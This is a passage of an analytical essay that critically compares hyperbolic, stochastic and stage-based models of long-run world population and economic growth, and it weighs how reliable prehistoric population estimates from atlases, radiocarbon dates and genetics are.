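Other researchers have needed more than one constant too. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, fitted one hyperbola to the period from 10,000 to 500 BC and another to the period after AD 500. The first has a constant of 2.21% per billion people and the second 0.34%, a ratio of 6.5. Nielsen still rejects the idea that growth ever took off from stagnation, and finds no sign of the Industrial Revolution in the population figures. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds a break at about the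 time of the Industrial Revolution. He dates strictly hyperbolic growth only from around 1700, when the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, and attributes the change to industry and fossil fuels. His constant for the period after 1700 is 263 billion person-years.

Yakovenko's result for early farming is harder to reconcile with the theory. He finds that the population grew almost exponentially between 10,000 and 3000 BC, multiplying by about 2.7 every 2,800 years. Extrapolating that growth back from his figure of 4.5 million people in 10,000 BC gives a population of only two in about 51,000 BC. The growth rate must therefore have been much lower for most of the delay, and it rose before the population had become much larger.

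Kremer had the same difficulty when he compared separate parts of the world. For the Old World to grow from its estimated population in 10,000 BC to its population in 1500, he needed a constant of 3.35% per billion people, more than six times the one from his regression. He suggests that the estimate for 10,000 BC may be too low. If 10 million people were alive then and the world is treated as a single unit, the constant falls to 0.85%.

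The size of the jump depends on the population series. Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, used other estimates and found a constant of 0.21% before 1600 and 0.51% after it, with no surge when farming began. He noted that the series Kremer later used for the millennia after 10,000 BC differs systematically from everyone else's. An older series by the ecologist Edward Deevey, which Kremer reprints, puts the population in 4000 BC at 86.5 million instead of 7 million. With Deevey's figures, growth per billion person-years only doubles, from about 0.28% before 8000 BC to 0.59% from then until AD 1, so a single constant fits his series much better than it fits the one Kremer used.

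### The curve has no starting point

The formula doesn't refer to *Homo sapiens*, which enters the calculation only through an estimate that about a million people were alive in 300,000 BC. Starting from Kremer's figure of 125,000 *Homo erectus* in 1,000,000 BC, the formula predicts a wait of 1.5 million years, but the actual wait was a third shorter.

The hyperbola that ends in 2027 can be extended backwards indefinitely. With Kremer's constant, it gives about 630,000 people in 300,000 BC and about 14 at the Big Bang. The second figure is absurd as history, but it shows that the curve does not start when a species appears. If new fossils moved the origin of *Homo sapiens* back to 500,000 years ago, the delay would become longer by definition, but the curve would not change. The model predicts how long a population of a given size takes to reach the end of the curve, so an error in the population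 estimate changes the predicted delay by the same factor. Starting from 300,000 BC, the delay would be 382,000 years for half a million people and 95,000 years for two million.

In *Hominid evolution*, the physicist Carter (2010) does give *Homo sapiens* a special place. He divides human evolution into a phase in which brains grew and a later one, beginning with our species, in which technology and population grew. For the second phase he uses a single constant of about 200 billion person-years. Assuming that genes and technology evolve in similar ways, he explains the constant as a human generation of 20 years multiplied by the roughly 10 billion bits of information in the genome. The product is about the right size, but he means both the constant and the explanation only as orders of magnitude. A fixed genome also does not explain why growth per person-year would have changed as much as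 Kremer's series implies.

A date would matter if people became more inventive then, because *k* would change. Roodman suggests this happened when language emerged, which he places 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. This is one reason he prefers to fit his model without the earlier data. Kremer's figures imply that about 3.1 million people were alive 45,000 years ago. Starting from then, the formula predicts a wait of 62,000 years. This time the predicted wait is too long, but the error is no larger than it is when starting from 300,000 BC.

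## Fitting curves to a million years of population and output

Researchers estimate the scale effect *B* by fitting curves to long series of population or output, because they can't observe it directly. Their estimates range from about 0.4 to 1.4, which allows for a delay of anywhere from a few thousand years to nearly four million.

### The doomsday curve

The 1960 fit by von Foerster and colleagues started from communication, not invention. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They noted that most animals compete for food and space, so crowding slows their growth. Creatures that can talk may form coalitions instead, and a larger coalition may cope better with nature. They therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of the population, which leads to this formula:

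population = *K* / (years left)^*k*

The exponent *k* is 1 divided by the scale effect *B*.

They gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from another. Then they chose the values that minimized the squared errors. Besides the end date in November 2026, this gave a *k* of 0.990, plus or minus 0.009, which makes *B* about 1.01. The curve typically differed from the estimates by 7%.

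It is unsurprising that a curve with three adjustable numbers closely fits a series that rises so steadily. Their stronger evidence is a calculation that Charlemagne, using the formula and the population figures of his own time, could have predicted the end date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

They also ran the curve backwards, mainly for fun, and got about 200,000 people a million years ago. Deevey published a rough estimate of 125,000 that same autumn. If his figure is anywhere near the truth, a curve fitted to two thousand years of data was nearly right for a date five hundred times further back. But the same curve gives about 16 million people in 10,000 BC, four times the number in Kremer's series, so it is least accurate around the time the delay ended.

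### Kremer's 37 growth rates

Kremer worked with growth rates instead of levels. He fitted a straight line to 37 growth rates between 1,000,000 BC and 1990, relating each one to the population at the start of its period. The line would be flat if population had no effect, and would slope upwards and pass through zero if growth were strictly hyperbolic. Its estimated slope is 0.524 percentage points for each additional billion people, with a standard error of 0.026, and it misses zero by only 0.002 percentage points. The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

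Random errors in the population figures could not easily produce this result. If an estimate is too low, growth over the next period looks too fast, so such errors make small populations seem to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what he found. Other scholars' series gave similar slopes: 0.522 with Deevey's figures, 0.497 with Colin Clark's and 0.816 with John Durand's, although Durand's series supplied only five growth rates.

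The 92% is almost no evidence about the long delay, however. Only two of the 37 growth rates come from that period, and the method measures errors in percentage points, which are tiny when growth is tiny. With a slope of 0.524, the population should have grown by about 0.004% a year after 4000 BC, but in Kremer's data it grew by 0.069%. After 1850 it should have grown by 0.63% a year, but it grew by 0.40%. The first prediction is wrong by a factor of 19 and the second by a factor of 1.6, yet the second counts as the larger error because it is off by 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.065 for the first.

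Kremer also looked for dates at which the relationship changed, by checking whether separate lines before and after a date fit much better than a single line. In some versions he gave longer periods more weight, because averages over long periods vary less. He found no clear break at 200 BC or 1970 in these versions, but he found signs of both without the weights. A break at 1800 shows up only if the data stop in 1960. He suggests that people may have become more productive at research around 1800, or that a group of related inventions became possible at around the same time.

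He does not think the industrial age explains the whole pattern, because growth clearly sped up before it. In his figures, the population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then until AD 1, and by 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600.

All these tests assume that *B* is 1. When Kremer estimated *B* as well, he got 1.03 for the full sample, with a standard error of 0.08, and 1.22 for the sample that stops in 1960, before falling birth rates affected the data. Without weights, he got 0.907 and 1.43 for the two samples. He advises readers to take these estimates "with a grain of salt", because quite different values fit almost equally well.

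If 900 million people in 1800 again have 227 years left, one million people would have waited about 109,000 years with a *B* of 0.907, 250,000 years with 1.03 and 910,000 years with 1.22. Kremer's data are therefore compatible with a delay of the right length, but also with a much shorter or longer one.

### A singularity in 2052

The end date and the scale effect are hard to estimate separately. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted United Nations population figures from AD 0 to 1998. Their plain curve reaches infinity in 2078 and has a *k* of about 1.9, or a *B* (1/*k*) of about 0.53. In other fits they fixed the end date in advance, and Yakovenko points out that their *k* was then 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. Moving the end date from 2030 to 2050 thus lowers *B* from 1.14 to 0.88.

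To narrow down the date, they added waves to the curve, with peaks that get closer together as that date approaches. The best fit then reaches infinity in 2056. They repeated the fit on eight versions of the series, which differed by a few dates at the beginning or end, and settled on 2052, plus or minus 10 years.

That margin is too narrow because it describes only the spread among similar fits, assuming that the waves exist. Adding the waves cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size, but it also raised the number of adjustable parameters from four to seven, for a series with only three dates before 1500. The version that stopped in 1970 gave clearly different results. Johansen and Sornette defend the waves by pointing to similar patterns they had found in cracking materials and stock-market bubbles, but this analogy is weak support for three extra parameters.

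They treat the singularity as a sign that growth must change its character, not as a forecast of infinite population, and they see the slowdown since 1970 as the beginning of that change. Their data start in AD 0, so the fit has no direct bearing on the long delay before human dominance.

### Shocks that change what follows

All these methods treat history as a smooth curve with a separate error at each date. Roodman objects that a shock in one period also alters growth in the next. Suppose a disaster permanently destroys a tenth of a population's capacity to feed itself. On the strict hyperbola, the time left before the singularity grows by one ninth. A disaster that strikes when 191,000 years remain delays the singularity by about 21,000 years, while one that strikes when 1,000 years remain delays it by 111. Lucky discoveries bring the singularity closer. Possible histories therefore vary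 much more than they would if each period's error were independent.

Kremer's regression is also inconsistent on this point. It uses the same formula for every gap between his dates, though the gaps range from 10 to 700,000 years. A formula that is right over five years cannot be exactly right over ten, because a shock in the first five years changes the growth rate in the second five.

Roodman's model includes the shocks from the start:

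1. Output grows at a rate of *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year.
2. A constant, δ, adds to this rate or subtracts from it. If δ is negative, people steadily lose some of their capacity to produce, for example because tools wear out.
3. Random shocks push output up or down at every instant, and growth continues from the new level. The constant σ sets how large they are.
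4. For any starting output, the equation gives a probability for each possible output at each later date. Roodman picks the values of *s*, *B*, δ and σ that make each observation as likely as possible, given the one before.

He multiplied population by income per head to get GWP. He assumed an income of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier, so for those dates his output series is Kremer's population series multiplied by $400.

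His preferred fit uses 36 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and produced the *B* of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, half of the model's possible futures reach infinity by 2047, and the standard error of that date is eight years. Most of the historical observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, so it describes the last 12,000 years fairly well. Raising or lowering the ancient figures by the full width of their supposed uncertainty keeps *B* between 0.49 and 0.62.

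For population over the same period, Roodman finds a *B* about half as large as Kremer's 1.03. The difference in method probably doesn't explain this, because when he simulated histories with a known *B*, Kremer's method gave estimates that scattered almost three times as widely as his own but averaged only 0.02 too high. A likelier reason is that his series includes the decades of slowing population growth up to 2019. His method also gives ancient observations more influence, since it does not measure their errors in percentage points.

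### A 97.8% chance that growth never takes off

Roodman also fitted the model to output from 1,000,000 BCE onwards. The estimate of *B* hardly changed, at 0.52, but the model now implies a 97.8% chance that growth never takes off, starting from output in 1,000,000 BCE. In 98 of the 99 simulated histories he plotted, humanity never escapes decline. In the other, growth explodes within 250,000 years.

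His estimates show where the 97.8% comes from. They include a steady loss of about 0.004% a year, which on its own would halve output every 17,500 years. Growth from the feedback has to exceed this loss, and without shocks it does so only when output is above a break-even level:

break-even output = (−δ / *s*)^(1/*B*)

With Roodman's values, the break-even level is about $77 million a year, or the output of some 190,000 people at $400 each. His series starts below that level, with 125,000 people producing $50 million, so their output tends to shrink. Only a rare run of good luck raises it enough that it tends to grow instead.

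He offers two readings. The first is that the model is roughly right and humanity was lucky. People can study the history of growth only if growth took off, so they will always look back on a success, however unlikely it was. The second is that the model leaves out too much, and he says it surely does. Its single variable cannot represent the Malthusian adjustment between income and population, which would have steadied the economy. It also uses the same constants before and after people acquired language.

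The second reading is more convincing, because luck could explain how a small population got past the danger of decline, but not why a million people then remained hunter-gatherers for nearly 300,000 years. Kremer's figures put the population at a million by 300,000 BC, when output would have been about five times the break-even level. Without the shocks, Roodman's equation takes that population to the singularity in only about 27,000 years, less than a tenth of the actual wait. With these values, the model predicts either decline or a fairly quick explosion, and a long period of very slow growth is unlikely.

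This is why Roodman's model has trouble with a long near-stasis followed by an explosion. In his preferred fit, which starts in 10,000 BCE, the chance that growth never takes off falls to about one in six billion. Because this fit begins when the delay ends, it cannot test an explanation of the delay, though leaving out the earlier figures may do little harm for many other questions about growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which analyses a similar output series, reports that its conclusions do not seem sensitive to population estimates before 10,000 BCE.

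### Growth in separate stages

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Hanson (1998), describes the same history without a hyperbola. A version revised in 2000 fits a sum of four exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output since 2,000,000 BC. Each curve grows at its own constant rate, and the fastest one eventually outgrows the others. Most of the estimates come from the economic historian Brad De Long, but Hanson replaced the oldest ones.

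| Mode of growth | Doubling time | Largest part of output from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | AD 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | AD 1903 |

The average error is 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The mode without a clear interpretation seems to be there only because growth sped up gradually between farming and industry. Hanson therefore prefers a second version, with three modes and an adjustable speed of transition. Its doubling times for hunting and farming, 224,000 and 909 years, are similar to those in the first version, but industry doubles every 6.3 years and becomes the largest part only in 2020. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later summary for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum, he returned to a 15-year doubling time for industry and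 calculated that growth became 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry.

On this account, the delay was the hunting mode, in which growth was slow and did not speed up. The oldest figures in his series fit this. The population rises from 10,000 in 2,000,000 BC to half a million in about 750,000 BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC, doubling every 221,000 years in the first interval and every 247,000 in the second. But the middle figure is doubtful, because Roodman found that the density and land area given in its source multiply to 9.65 million people. With that correction, the population would have shrunk during the second interval.

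Even Deevey's figures, which Kremer and Roodman use and which favour the feedback, show much less acceleration within prehistory than the feedback predicts. The population doubled every 233,000 years between 1,000,000 and 300,000 BC, and every 145,000 years from then until 10,000 BC. On the strict hyperbola, the second doubling time should have been only about 38,000 years. These few rough estimates are not conclusive, but they fit a slow, steady stage at least as well as the early part of a hyperbola.

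Hanson's model does not explain when its stages begin. His farming curve doubles every 860 years, so extending it backwards from 4700 BC puts it below the output of a single person before about 23,000 BC. Nothing in the model explains why farming started growing then instead of 100,000 years earlier. Hanson chose the curve's starting level to match the data, so his model does not predict the length of the delay.

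He does suggest reasons for the timing. A new mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or a larger economy might have more chances to discover one. In the second case, more people would still bring the next mode sooner, and growth would look stepwise in detail but hyperbolic over the long run. Roodman similarly argues that if each mode is faster than the last and new ones keep arriving, the sequence also ends in a singularity.

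The two pictures differ most in how they describe the end of the delay. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicts that growth sped up smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. He therefore expects no comparable revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago.

Yakovenko's refit of population since 10,000 BCE combines a steady rate with a hyperbola:

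growth rate = 1/*T* + *N*/*C*

Here *N* is the population, and *T* and *C* are constants. When the population is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential, as he finds for the period from 10,000 to 3000 BCE. Later the second term makes growth accelerate, and it overtakes the first when the population reaches 390 million, in about 1191. One pair of constants is not enough, because the curve that fits the data up to 1700 gives only 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the real number, and does not reach infinity until 3130. He therefore uses new constants after about 1693, which move the singularity to 2030.

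Yakovenko's steady term is positive, at about 0.036% a year, while the one in Roodman's million-year fit is negative, probably because their data start at different times. Yakovenko's data begin when the population was already growing much faster than during the delay, so his steady term has to raise early growth above what a hyperbola gives. Roodman's longer series includes the delay, so his has to hold early growth down. A single equation with a steady term and a hyperbolic term would have to do both. Some of the steadiness in Yakovenko's results may also come from his source, a database that fills the gaps between older estimates by interpolation.

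### Comparing the fits

A model with more adjustable parameters will nearly always fit better, even if it is wrong, so the table lists how many parameters each fit uses. All values of *B* have been converted to the same definition.

| Fit | Series | Adjustable numbers | *B* | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Foerster and colleagues | Population, AD 0–1958 | 3 | 1.01 | 2026 |
| Kremer, with *B* free | Population, 1,000,000 BC–1990 | 3 | 1.03 | Not given |
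| Johansen and Sornette, plain curve | Population, AD 0–1998 | 4 | 0.53 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with waves | Population, AD 0–1998 | 7 | About 0.74 | 2052 |
| Roodman, preferred fit | Output, 10,000 BCE–2019 | 4 | 0.55 | 2047 (median) |
| Hanson, four modes | Output, 2,000,000 BC–AD 2000 | 8 | None | None |
| Yakovenko, two periods | Population, 10,000 BCE–2000 | 6 | 1, plus a steady term | 2030 |

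Statisticians correct for this by adding a penalty for each extra number in a model. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule, that penalty is the natural logarithm of the number of observations. Hanson's model uses eight numbers, five more than a general hyperbola, so with 54 observations its extra penalty is about 20 points. If his average errors are typical, the better fit improves the score by about 185 points, so the model with stages still scores much better than the hyperbola.

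That calculation assumes the errors are independent, but they are not. Hanson reports that the remaining errors come mostly in swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so several neighbouring observations often repeat the same information. If the 54 observations contained only ten independent pieces of information, the gain would drop to about 34 points and the penalty to about 12. The stages model would still score better, but a model with eight adjustable numbers can match ten pieces of information almost perfectly even if it is wrong.

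Correlated errors weaken Kremer's results as well. The Durbin-Watson statistic, which is about 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated, is only 1.10 in his main regression. By a rule of thumb, his 37 growth rates carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. The statistic rises to 1.73 if he allows for breaks at 200 BC and 1970, so the errors may be correlated partly because the relationship he estimated changed over time.

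A fair comparison would also include the same kind of shocks in both models. Hanson compared his exponential stages with a smooth hyperbola, so every plague and recovery counted as an error in the hyperbola's fit. Roodman's version allows for such swings because its shocks have lasting effects. Roodman decisively rejected steady exponential growth, but he tested only one exponential for the whole period, not a series of them. Neither has therefore shown that his model outperforms the other's best model.

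Forecasts are a harder test, because a model's extra parameters cannot be adjusted to match data that were left out of the fit. Fitted only to data up to 1900, Hanson's four-mode model predicts that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred three-mode version predicts only 22-fold growth. When Roodman refitted his model at each date using only earlier data, output was higher than predicted during the first century of the Industrial Revolution and lower than predicted after 1960. On this test the four-mode model does better for the twentieth century. But the industrial mode was already under way by 1900, so the result does not show that anyone could have predicted a new mode before it began.

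Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, ran a similar comparison on modern productivity. They tested exponential growth against additive growth, in which productivity rises by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage. Additive growth did better, both in a Bayesian comparison that began by treating it as unlikely and in a comparison with professional forecasts. Looking further back, Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that the fixed yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This history is also stepwise, but it covers productivity in recent centuries, not prehistoric population.

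### What a good fit leaves open

Even a perfect hyperbolic fit would not prove that more people caused faster growth, because the population at any date is the result of all earlier growth. If a more favorable climate or better institutions sped up growth over thousands of years, the population would also be largest when growth was fastest, and a regression like Kremer's would show a strong correlation between the two.

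Kremer argues that few other variables could fit as well, because the growth rate rose faster and faster. The calendar year, for example, explains almost nothing once population is in the equation. He doubts that income per head could explain much either, since it probably grew far less than population, which rose 35-fold or more between 10,000 and 200 BC. But he acknowledges that an exponential function of the year can replace population completely if it rises at the right speed, and that a series of historical events might also account for the data. He prefers population because a simple theory predicted its relationship with growth. That is a reason to favour population, but it doesn't test whether population caused the growth.

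Kremer's regional results show how easily the correlation can appear. He ran the same regression for India from 200 BC to 1975, using only India's population, and the line accounted for 78% of the variation in its growth rate. Yet people in India also used inventions from elsewhere, so by his theory their growth should have depended on a much larger population. The Indian line fits because the populations of India and the world grew together. World totals have the same limitation, since they record only one history. Kremer then turned to regions that had no contact with one another before 1500, to separate the effect of population from everything else that changed over time.

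## How far the ancient population figures can be trusted

All the curves fitted to prehistory, and Kremer's regional comparisons, use population figures estimated from very little evidence. Some ancient states counted their subjects, but nobody counted prehistoric hunter-gatherers or the first farmers. Most figures for the time before farming come from multiplying a guess about population density by a guess about how much land people occupied.

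### Figures before 10,000 BC

Kremer's three figures for dates before 10,000 BC all come from Deevey. Roodman reports that Deevey estimated about 1 million people for 300,000 BC by assuming 0.012 people per square kilometre on 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land. This total includes every human species then alive, including Neanderthals. If it is right, *Homo sapiens* numbered fewer than a million at the start of the delay and grew more than fourfold during it, partly by replacing the other species.

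Kremer relies on McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) for population figures from 10,000 BC to 1900. They started their earliest estimates with gorillas, which live at a density of about one per square kilometre. Meat-eating animals live at lower densities than plant-eating ones, because most of the energy is lost at each step along the food chain. McEvedy and Jones therefore gave early humans a tenth of the gorilla's density, and noted that Aboriginal Australians had lived at about that density. They estimated that *Homo erectus* ranged over 68 million square kilometres, perhaps a quarter of it habitable, giving a population of 1.7 million.

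McEvedy and Jones saw no reason to change this figure when *Homo sapiens* took over. Later, people learned to live in the cold and reached Australia and the Americas, which roughly doubled their territory. McEvedy and Jones concluded that the population "must have been approaching the 4 million mark" by 10,000 BC. Kremer's figure for the end of the delay therefore rests on their assumption that people had spread out but had hardly become more densely settled.

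The table compares these figures with those of Biraben and the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. In *The rising numbers of humankind*, Biraben added up separate estimates for each continent. In 1984, Weiss published a figure for early humans, which Hanson used, and another for the start of farming, which BioNumbers lists in *Human Population Size at onset of Neolithic 10000 years before present*.

| Date | Estimate by | People (millions) | Basis |
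|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–500,000 BC | Weiss | 0.5 | Density times area, but the printed numbers give 9.65 |
| 300,000 BC | Deevey | 1.0 | 0.012 per km² on 85 million km² |
| Until about 100,000 BC | McEvedy and Jones | 1.7 | 0.1 per km² on 17 million km² |
| 50,000–40,000 BC | Biraben | 1.5 | Sum of continents |
| 25,000 BC | Deevey | 3.34 | Density times area |
| 10,000 BC | McEvedy and Jones | 4 | Larger territory at a similar density |
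| About 8000 BC | Weiss | 6 | Not stated by BioNumbers |

When Roodman wrote to Weiss about the mismatch in the first row, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. It is not clear which number is wrong. Half a million people on Weiss's 34.5 million square kilometres would mean a density of 0.0145 people per square kilometre, close to Deevey's, so the error may be in the printed density rather than the total.

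Estimates for similar dates differ by a factor of about two, which is enough to change whether growth appears to speed up or slow down. In Kremer's series, the population grew by about 0.00044% a year from 300,000 to 25,000 BC and by 0.0012% a year from then until 10,000 BC. Growth therefore appears to speed up during the delay, as the feedback predicts, but the second rate is calculated from a guess by Deevey and a guess by McEvedy and Jones. If the population in 10,000 BC was 3.5 million instead of 4 million, growth slowed down.

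### A single paragraph for the first farmers

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in the atlas. According to a summary published by EPFL, a Swiss university, the atlas estimates that growth picked up around 5000 BC, and that the population rose by half in the next thousand years, then doubled every millennium until it reached 50 million in 1000 BC.

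Kremer's estimates of 7 million people in 4000 BC and 14 million in 3000 BC follow this rule. No version of the simple feedback could reproduce the sudden jump in growth per person-year after 4000 BC, but the rule itself may have produced that jump. The rule may also have produced the steady doubling that followed, so the doubling is weak evidence of exponential growth.

Later figures have the same weakness. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, collects McEvedy and Jones's admissions that they had almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and none for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century. Their atlas still gives totals for both, and it assigns 35% of countries the same percentage growth between AD 1 and 1000. They say they have not pulled their figures out of the sky, then add, "Well, not often." They expected careful reasoning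 to give an answer that was "fairly certain within an order of magnitude", which is a reasonable standard for an atlas but a poor one for measuring small changes in growth rates.

McEvedy and Jones also defended a low total for AD 1 on the grounds, quoted by Guinnane, that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone accepted. A test that finds exponential growth in these data may therefore only reflect their assumption. Biraben complained that most writers on ancient population get round the lack of evidence in the same way.

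Agreement between sources is weak evidence that the figures are accurate, because later authors copied or adjusted earlier ones. Roodman finds that published world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%. Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, trace even the consensus about the centuries after 1650 largely to Walter Willcox, who was keen to show that European expansion had made the world's population grow.

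HYDE, a database built for climate modelling, also draws on the atlas, but it gives a margin of error for each date. The margins are 1% for 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC, so the range for the earliest date extends down to zero people. HYDE gives no probability that the true figure falls inside these ranges, so they are best read as a rough ranking of the dates by uncertainty.

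The population in AD 1 is uncertain enough that growth may not have accelerated between the start of farming and 1600. In Kremer's figures, growth was twice as fast from AD 1 to 1600 as from 10,000 BC to AD 1. If 277 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the two rates would be equal, at 0.042% a year. HYDE's uncertainty range for AD 1 extends to almost 300 million. Roodman's check on his estimate of *B* does not cover this case, because he raised or lowered all the ancient figures together. An error at one date can change the shape of the curve much more than an error shared by all the dates.

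### Population curves from radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can also estimate population from the remains people left. Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die. A laboratory measures how much is left in a piece of charcoal or bone. The amount in the air has varied over time, so researchers use a calibration curve to convert the measurement into a range of calendar years, some more probable than others. When they add up these ranges for thousands of samples from one region, the total should be higher for periods when more people were alive to light fires and leave rubbish. This total shows only relative changes in population, not the number of people.

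*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the hunter-gatherer population there grew by an average of 0.041% a year, a rate that doubles a population in about 1,700 years. Published curves for Australia and for Europe, where people were taking up farming, gave nearly the same rate. Zahid and colleagues conclude that farming did not speed up long-run growth, and that something common to all humans, such as global climate or biology, determined the growth rate.

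This fits poorly with the feedback account. At 0.041% a year, a population multiplies about 18 times in 7,000 years. If growth in Wyoming and Colorado had depended on the number of people living there, the growth rate should have risen 18-fold under a strict hyperbola, or about fivefold with Roodman's *B* of 0.55. Instead, the data stay within a factor of 1.5 of a steady exponential about 90% of the time. The feedback could still operate across a wider area whose population grew differently, but then it is hard to see why separate continents with such different populations all grew at the same pace.

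There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. Zahid and colleagues chose those 7,000 years because growth looked exponential then, and left out the next 3,000, in which the curve levels off and falls. People had also reached the Americas fairly recently, so some of the growth may come from people spreading into new land. The only comparison that does not use radiocarbon is a population series from HYDE, which is based partly on McEvedy and Jones, so its agreement with the other curves confirms very little.

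The method also has biases. Older remains have had longer to rot or wash away, so researchers scale up the older part of the curve. The correction used for Wyoming and Colorado raises the oldest part about 2.4 times as much as the youngest. Without it, the estimated growth rate would have been about 0.053%. Calibration can create false spikes, and Zahid and colleagues suspect that several of their spikes are false. A harder problem is that people who change their way of life may leave more or less datable material per person. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, distrusts the curves for this reason. The problem is worst when people start farming, which is when the curves matter most.

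Skeletons provide a partial check on these figures, because a growing population has many children and so more of its dead are young. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* reports no trend in the share of young skeletons before farming, then about 720 years of growth after farming arrived, followed by nearly 1,000 years of relative stability. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* finds similar growth in the central Mediterranean, where the population rose sharply about 8,100 years ago and peaked 600 years later.

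These bursts need not contradict the slow average that Zahid and colleagues found. If a population doubled in 720 years and then stood still for 1,000, its growth over the whole period would average 0.04% a year. The burst would hardly show in a single exponential fitted to several thousand years. In some regions the population fell after the boom. In *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, Roe and Hinz (2024) call it an open question whether early farming itself caused such declines.

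### Booms and crashes that the curves cannot show

Recent hunter-gatherers have grown far faster than 0.04% a year. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020) lists rates of 0.26% for the Dobe !Kung of southern Africa, 1.6% for the Hadza of Tanzania and 2% for the Ache of Paraguay. At 1% a year, 100 people would have a billion descendants in about 1,600 years. Anthropologists call this contradiction the forager population paradox, and several think prehistoric populations must have repeatedly grown quickly and then crashed.

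Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether radiocarbon dates would reveal such a pattern. They simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it, added realistic measurement errors and built the usual curve. The booms and crashes disappeared, leaving only the long-run average. Tax records show that real populations can rise and fall like the simulated one. Sámi communities in northern Finland and Norway grew by 1% to 3% a year in some periods during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and lost many people in others. A major crash in Finland between 1645 and 1655 followed rapid growth and came with complaints about hunger and a shortage of game.

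Steady growth at a tiny rate would be very hard to maintain. Zahid and colleagues calculate that, under the death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, 4.11 births per woman would produce growth of 0.04% a year, and 4.15 would double that rate. By the same arithmetic, one extra child for every 2,000 women would raise growth from zero to the delay's average of about 0.0005%. Something must have repeatedly brought births and deaths back into balance. The Malthusian limit would do that, which supports one half of the feedback account but doesn't show whether inventions were raising the limit.

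Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that the environment limited hunter-gatherer populations, which could not keep growing unless the land produced more food. That seems too strong, since a fishing net or a boat lets people use food that was already there. Still, their argument suggests that a rise in population estimates based on radiocarbon dates may be due to a better climate rather than new ideas.

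### Population size from genes

Radiocarbon dating is no use for most of the delay, because too little carbon-14 survives in anything much older than about 50,000 years. Genetic evidence reaches further back. Two people's copies of the same stretch of DNA descend from a common ancestor, and the number of differences between them indicates how long ago that ancestor lived. That ancestor tends to be more recent in a small population. Geneticists can therefore work out the effective population size, which is how large an idealised, randomly mating population would have to be to produce the genetic diversity seen in people today.

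Some genetic results suggest that the population grew well before farming. 23andMe (2009) reports that the geneticist Michael Hammer and colleagues studied DNA from four African populations and found signs of a population surge 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Zahid and colleagues also cite genetic evidence that people lived in small, isolated groups close to extinction for the first 100,000 years of the species. If the population stayed small for that long and then surged, its growth would not look much like a smooth curve.

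Effective population size can fall while the number of people rises. One commenter on Garfinkel's post gives the example of a tribe with better farming that wipes out and replaces a distant one. The total population may grow quickly while genetic diversity, and with it the effective size, falls. For humans the effective size is around 10,000, far below any plausible count of people. Garfinkel had hoped that its growth rate would roughly match that of the real population, but accepted that it probably doesn't. Genetic curves are therefore better evidence that something happened to a population than of how many people there were.

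### A long acceleration or one transition?

Garfinkel wanted to know whether growth had been speeding up since farming began or had jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution. He fitted the general hyperbolic rule to the old population estimates up to 1700 and found a *B* between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes 0 and falls well short of 1. He stopped at 1700 because including later data would give a positive *B* even if growth had jumped once, for example from zero before 1700 to a steady 2% afterwards.

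The estimate depends on how the intervals are weighted. When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, *B* was significantly above zero for most end dates, but largely because of one growth rate, for 10,000 to 5000 BC. He doesn't much trust either version because the data are so poor. He concludes that people know very little about growth before modern times, and that a single modern transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

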